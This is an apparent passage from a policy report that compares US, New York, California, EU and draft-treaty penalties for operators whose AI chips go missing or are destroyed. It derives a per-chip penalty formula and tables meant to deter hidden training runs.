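California's SB 53 caps penalties at $1 million per violation. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, with extra duties for those with annual revenue over $500 million. These large developers must publish a safety framework, report serious incidents, and regularly send the state a summary of the risks from models they use in-house. Mondaq's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* describes the law as concerning risks of 50 or more deaths or $1 billion in damage, so a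 lost chip is not an incident under it. An operator that left a hidden model out of four quarterly summaries might owe $4 million.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The legislature originally set penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. An amendment cut these to $1 million and $3 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. It also replaced a compute-based definition of large developers with California's revenue threshold. A revenue threshold suits a law about products on sale, but it leaves out an operator with thousands of chips and little revenue. The New York Law Journal (2025) calls the stakes "modest" and reports that the governor pressed for lower penalties. The state's attorney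 general can sue over missing reports and false statements, which do not include missing chips.

Fines this small do not deter a valuable run, but they also give an operator little reason to destroy chips. A 100-day run of 10²⁵ FLOP would use about 1,300 B200s. New ones cost $40,000 each, so destroying them all to avoid a $1 million fine would cost the operator $52 million.

The EU's larger fine could encourage operators to destroy chips if the Commission began reading them without also fining operators for missing ones. An operator facing a $2 billion fine would gain from destroying those 1,300 chips if doing so lowered the chance of proof by only three percentage points. At present it would not lower the chance at all, because the Commission's evidence comes from documents and the model.

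### Export controls and destroyed records

The US Export Control Reform Act lets the Commerce Department impose a civil penalty of $300,000 per violation (about $374,000 by 2025, after adjustment for inflation) or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. A person who wilfully violates the rules can face a criminal fine of $1 million and 20 years in prison. The department can also bar a company from receiving US exports.

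The option of setting the civil penalty at twice the transaction's value greatly raises the maximum for AI chips. An operator abroad that illegally obtained 13,000 B200s for $520 million could face a penalty of about $1 billion. In 2023 the department fined the disk-drive maker Seagate $300 million over sales to the Chinese company Huawei, which it said was more than twice its estimate of Seagate's profit on those sales. Very large penalties for mishandling hardware therefore have a precedent, but the offence is sending goods to the wrong place or person. An operator that bought its chips lawfully and destroyed them in its own data centre would normally have broken no export rule.

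Destroying AI chips might be a crime under another US law, which carries up to 20 years in prison for anyone who destroys a record, document or "tangible object" in order to obstruct a federal matter. In *Yates v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court overturned the conviction under this law of a fishing captain whose crew had thrown undersized fish overboard. The leading opinion limited "tangible object" to objects used to record or preserve information. A chip that kept a usage record would probably qualify, but a prosecutor would find this harder to argue about today's chips.

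The larger obstacle is that a prosecution requires a federal matter. Since January 2025 developers have not had to report large training runs to the federal government, so hiding one does not by itself obstruct a federal agency, but destroying chips during an export-control investigation could. The prosecutor would still have to prove intent, which an operator would try to leave in doubt.

A general US sentencing rule, which also covers wilful export violations, lets a court fine an offender up to twice the gross gain from a crime. By Becker's rule, a fine of twice the gain removes the expected profit if the chance of conviction is above one half, or above one third if the offender also loses the model. But the gain has to be in money, and the prosecution has to prove it to a jury beyond reasonable doubt, which would be very difficult if the operator used the model only in its own research.

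### The Chip Security Act

None of these laws requires a chip to keep a record of what it computes. The EU's documentation duty comes closest, but the developer writes the documentation itself. The Chip Security Act would not change this, because it concerns a chip's location.

On 4 December 2026 the Act was close to passing but not yet law. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, had agreed the day before to attach it and two other chip bills to the annual defence bill. Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval the plan needed. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026), quoting Politico, describes the agreement as his first sign of support. *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), from Senator Banks's office, says a House committee had approved versions of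 all three bills by July. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so the Act looks likely to pass, though its final wording could still change.

The most detailed recent text, June's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026), gives the Commerce Department a year to require a security mechanism on every advanced AI chip that leaves the United States. The mechanism has to show whether someone has diverted the chip to a country such as China. The department could accept location signals or audits. It could also accept regular statements from a reliable company that all its chips are accounted for, if the company controls their repair and disposal. The department could also keep a registry of exported chips, with the location and user of each. Chips inside the United States are exempt.

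Under Huizenga's text, destroying a chip abroad might lead to a report, because the final rule could require companies to tell the department when a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip has not been diverted, including when there is evidence of tampering. Any breach would count as an export-control violation. If the department treated each unconfirmed chip as a separate violation, the ordinary maximum of about $374,000 would in effect be a penalty for each missing chip. But the text does not specify how to count violations, and the department might well count one per shipment. An operator that could show the wreckage would also have a good defence, because a destroyed chip has not gone to China.

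A law on usage records would face stronger resistance than this bill has. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that an earlier draft put off more invasive measures, such as telemetry (data that a chip sends out about its own operation), until after a feasibility study. The Semiconductor Industry Association has called even location tracking "potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster says NVIDIA's staff told him they could track chips' locations, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, a campaign group that supports the bill, points out that chips already send out a lot of data on temperature and power use, and that prototype location checks run on H100s.

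According to Newsroom America, Foster plans a stricter bill for 2027 under which an advanced chip would need a licence to operate and could not connect without one. If the licence had to be renewed regularly, a verifier could read the chip's record at each renewal, although Foster has not proposed this.

NVIDIA may require usage records before Congress does. Faisal reports that on 30 November NVIDIA announced that specialist AI cloud companies outside the United States would have to adopt Fleet Intelligence, its previously optional monitoring service, which can track processors for US government audits. This is a condition of doing business with NVIDIA, not a legal duty, and NVIDIA would be monitoring its own customers. But it is the closest thing yet to a compulsory usage record that remains after a chip is destroyed.

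### Broken chips under a draft treaty

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* covers chip destruction in paragraph 7 of Article V. Broken, surplus and retired chips still count as working until a technical body certifies their destruction. States may not destroy chips without oversight, and they need permission to sell or reuse the parts. Each state must also send the technical body an updated register of its chips at least every 90 days, with serial numbers where available, and needs approval to move any of them.

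This changes the operator's choice mainly because the verifier no longer has to establish intent. Under Article V, a chip is out of place if it is neither in a declared facility nor covered by a certificate, whatever happened to it. In the earlier example, where the verifier had a 30% chance of establishing intent, removing that requirement would make the expected penalty more than three times as large. An honest operator that has a fire can still clear itself, because inspectors can certify the remains.

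The draft agreement's paragraph on chip destruction is much more useful for catching secret sales than hidden training runs. It doesn't require anyone to read a chip's record before the chip is destroyed, and the draft leaves the details of certification to an annex. That step would be easy to add for chips that still work. For chips that fail in service, the verifier would need a recent reading of the record from before the failure.

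The draft's very low limit widens this gap. At 40% utilisation, about 320 H100s can do 10²⁴ FLOP in 90 days. In that time, an owner of 100,000 H100s could lose roughly 800 to ordinary faults, at the 3.3% annual ceiling from Meta's data. Normal breakdowns between two updates of the register could therefore provide cover for more than twice the chips a forbidden run needs. Under the draft, inspectors would at first have continuing physical access to the chips, and tamper-resistant monitoring on the chips would be developed later. With either in place, detection would not depend on the register alone.

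The draft doesn't set a specific penalty for a missing chip. Article XII provides for "Protective Actions", and Article XI sets out a dispute process meant to prevent unnecessary ones. The draft's overview of enforcement lists economic sanctions, visa bans and, if needed, disruption of the dangerous AI project. The notes on Article V add that chips are easier to disable when they are gathered in a few declared sites, and that expecting their chips to be disabled should deter states from trying to break out.

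The threat to disable chips has the same weakness as confiscation. A state that expects to lose the implicated chips anyway gives up little by destroying them first. The threat works better if it also covers the state's other chips and if an unexplained loss is enough to trigger it. The draft presumes that any unauthorised AI development above its limits aims at superintelligence, but it does not presume that missing chips were used for forbidden work, so someone must still show that the development took place.

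Enforcement is also least certain against the two countries that matter most. The United States and China would be the first members of the treaty's Executive Council, which needs consensus for new decisions, so neither could expect the council to act against it. The draft relies on each to watch the other and respond on its own. The penalty for either country would therefore depend on what its rival is willing to risk, which no formula for m can account for.

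### The penalty that would deter

For a company, the penalty can be worked out with current figures. The formula derived earlier for an operator that loses the model if the verifier proves the run is

m ≥ [(1 − p₁)V − p₁F] ÷ N − k

where p₁ is the chance of proof after the operator has destroyed N chips. F is zero in the table below, since fines of $1 million to $3 million would not change any of the figures noticeably. With F at zero, the same penalty also stops an operator that has already finished a run from destroying the chips, even if inspectors would otherwise be certain to prove it.

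The chips are B200s that run for 100 days at 40% utilisation. A new chip is worth $40,000 and an ageing one $10,000. The values of the run are the low, middle and high estimates for a company. Matching them to three sizes of run is a judgement call, because all three estimates were for runs of about 10²⁶ FLOP. Each cell gives the total penalty, then the penalty per chip.

| Run | Chips | V | New chips, 10% chance of proof | New chips, 50% chance | Ageing chips, 10% chance | Ageing chips, 50% chance |
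|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, 10²⁵ FLOP | 1,300 | $200 million | $128 million ($98,000) | $48 million ($37,000) | $167 million ($128,000) | $87 million ($67,000) |
| Middle, 10²⁶ FLOP | 13,000 | $2 billion | $1.28 billion ($98,000) | $480 million ($37,000) | $1.67 billion ($128,000) | $870 million ($67,000) |
| Frontier, 10²⁷ FLOP | 130,000 | $10 billion | $3.8 billion ($29,000) | 0 | $7.7 billion ($59,000) | $3.7 billion ($28,000) |

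The penalty per chip is the same for the small and middle runs only because the assumed value and the number of chips both rise tenfold. For the frontier run the value rises fivefold, so there is less gain per chip to offset. At an even chance of proof, losing 130,000 new chips is enough to deter that run without any penalty.

The next table starts from the middle run on new chips with a 10% chance of proof and changes one assumption at a time, except in the last row.

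| Change | Total penalty | Penalty per chip |
|---|---|---|
| None | $1.28 billion | $98,000 |
| The run is worth $200 million | 0 | 0 |
| The run is worth $10 billion | $8.5 billion | $652,000 |
| The chance of proof is 50% | $480 million | $37,000 |
| Each chip is worth $10,000 | $1.67 billion | $128,000 |
| Efficient training needs only 5,100 chips | $1.6 billion | $313,000 |
| Efficient training, spread over a year on 1,400 chips | $1.74 billion | $1.25 million |

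The value of the run affects the total most and is also the least certain input. The price of chips matters less, because even a large change in the chip market changes the penalty fairly modestly. At the November rent of $9.52 an hour and an assumed running cost of $1.50, a B200 earns about $70,000 a year. A six-month wait for a replacement would therefore raise k to about $75,000 and lower the penalty per chip to about $63,000.

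The number of chips hardly affects the total penalty needed, but the last row has about a ninth of the chips and a penalty per chip almost 13 times as high (ignoring what the operator loses by waiting). A fixed charge of $98,000 per chip would not deter that run. Setting a minimum total for any large unexplained loss, and applying the charge per chip above it, would be safer.

### How the fines in force compare

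| Penalty | Maximum | What it grows with | Does a lost chip trigger it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 3% of the previous year's turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Size of the company | No |
| SB 53 | $1 million per violation | Number of violations | No |
| RAISE Act, from January 2027 | $1 million, then $3 million | Number of violations | No |
| US export controls, civil | About $374,000 or twice the transaction's value, per violation | Number of violations and value of the goods | Only if an export violation is involved |
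| US law on destroying records | 20 years in prison and a fine of up to twice the gain | The gain, if prosecutors can prove it | Only if someone destroyed it to obstruct a federal matter |

Fines set per violation do not grow with the operator's gain. Under SB 53, an operator would have to commit more than a thousand violations before the fines reached the $1.28 billion needed to deter the middle run.

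Turnover is a better measure, since a company with more customers can usually earn more from a better model, but the match is loose. A conglomerate with $400 billion in turnover could owe $12 billion for a run worth a tenth of the fine to it, while the start-up with a big cluster would owe far too little. The fine also depends on proof. If the chance of proof is 10%, the EU's $2 billion fine adds only $200 million to the expected penalty. To deter the middle run without any charge for missing chips, the fine would then have to be $12.8 billion, or 19% of a turnover of $68 billion. If the chance of proof is 50%, it would have to be only $960 million, or 1.4%. The present 3% is enough if the chance of proof is at least about 37%. The EU's fine is therefore roughly the right size if evidence survives the destruction of the chips, but much too small otherwise.

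No law now charges per chip. Such a charge would grow with the gain only to the extent that more valuable runs use more chips, but a verifier could prove it from the registry. If the ordinary export-control maximum of $374,000 applied to each unexplained loss, it would exceed every per-chip figure in the table of runs, though not the figures for a $10 billion run or a year-long run in the second table.

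### The case against very large penalties

The main objection to a large penalty is that it makes regulators' mistakes expensive. Suppose a fire destroys a hall with 13,000 new B200s. The owner loses $520 million in hardware and, if nobody can establish the cause, owes another $1.28 billion. If such a fire hits one hall in a thousand each year (an assumed rate), the expected penalty is about $1.3 million a year, or 0.25% of the value of the chips. An insurer could cover that cheaply, though the earlier worry about dishonest claims still applies. The full penalty could bankrupt an uninsured owner. Owners facing a penalty of this size should therefore have a real chance to prove their innocence, using either the remains or records that had already reached the verifier.

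Courts may also refuse to enforce a penalty this large. The US Constitution forbids excessive fines, and in *United States v. Bajakajian* (1998) the Supreme Court ruled that the government could not take all of the $357,144 in cash that a traveller was carrying out of the country. The money was lawful and his only offence was failing to report it, so the court found that taking all of it would be grossly disproportionate. An operator with missing chips would argue that it, too, had merely failed to account for lawful property. The regulator's best reply is that the penalty reflects the danger of an unrecorded training run, and that the law fixed the amount in advance using a published formula. That reply would be weaker for a flat $1.25 million penalty on a single $40,000 chip than for a penalty that applied only to losses large enough to hide a run.

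*Deterred investment.* An honest operator would pay the penalty on ordinary breakdowns. If 3.3% of its chips fail unreadably each year, which is probably too high, a penalty of $98,000 would cost it about $3,200 per chip annually. A B200 that is always rented out at $9.52 an hour brings in about $83,000 a year, so the penalty would take around 4% of revenue, before any allowance or rebate. That would annoy operators but probably wouldn't stop many projects. A penalty of $1.25 million per chip would take about half of revenue, which would stop many projects. Small developers would suffer most, because a few unlucky failures would affect a larger share of their chips. New York and California deal with this by placing the extra duties only on companies with high revenue. A rule about chips would do better to exempt owners of small clusters, since revenue is a poor guide to what a company could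 train.

Operators might also move their chips to a country without such a rule. In Congress, Huizenga's text addresses this kind of worry by requiring a yearly review of foreign chips. It also lets the Commerce Department waive the security requirements if they place an undue burden on US competitiveness and enough chips not subject to the rules are on the market. State penalties would be even easier to escape, and Mondaq notes that a federal executive order already suggests ways to challenge state AI laws.

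How easily an operator can avoid a penalty depends on what the penalty applies to. An operator can easily avoid a fine on data centres in one country by building elsewhere. The EU's fine applies to anyone who sells a model in the EU, wherever the chips are, so an operator can avoid it only by giving up European customers. US export controls still apply to a chip after it leaves the country. This works because American companies design most of the best chips and buyers have had few good alternatives. NVIDIA's new condition for foreign cloud companies relies on the same leverage, which would weaken if Chinese chips became good enough for large training runs. A penalty that raised the cost of owning American chips would give buyers another reason to switch.
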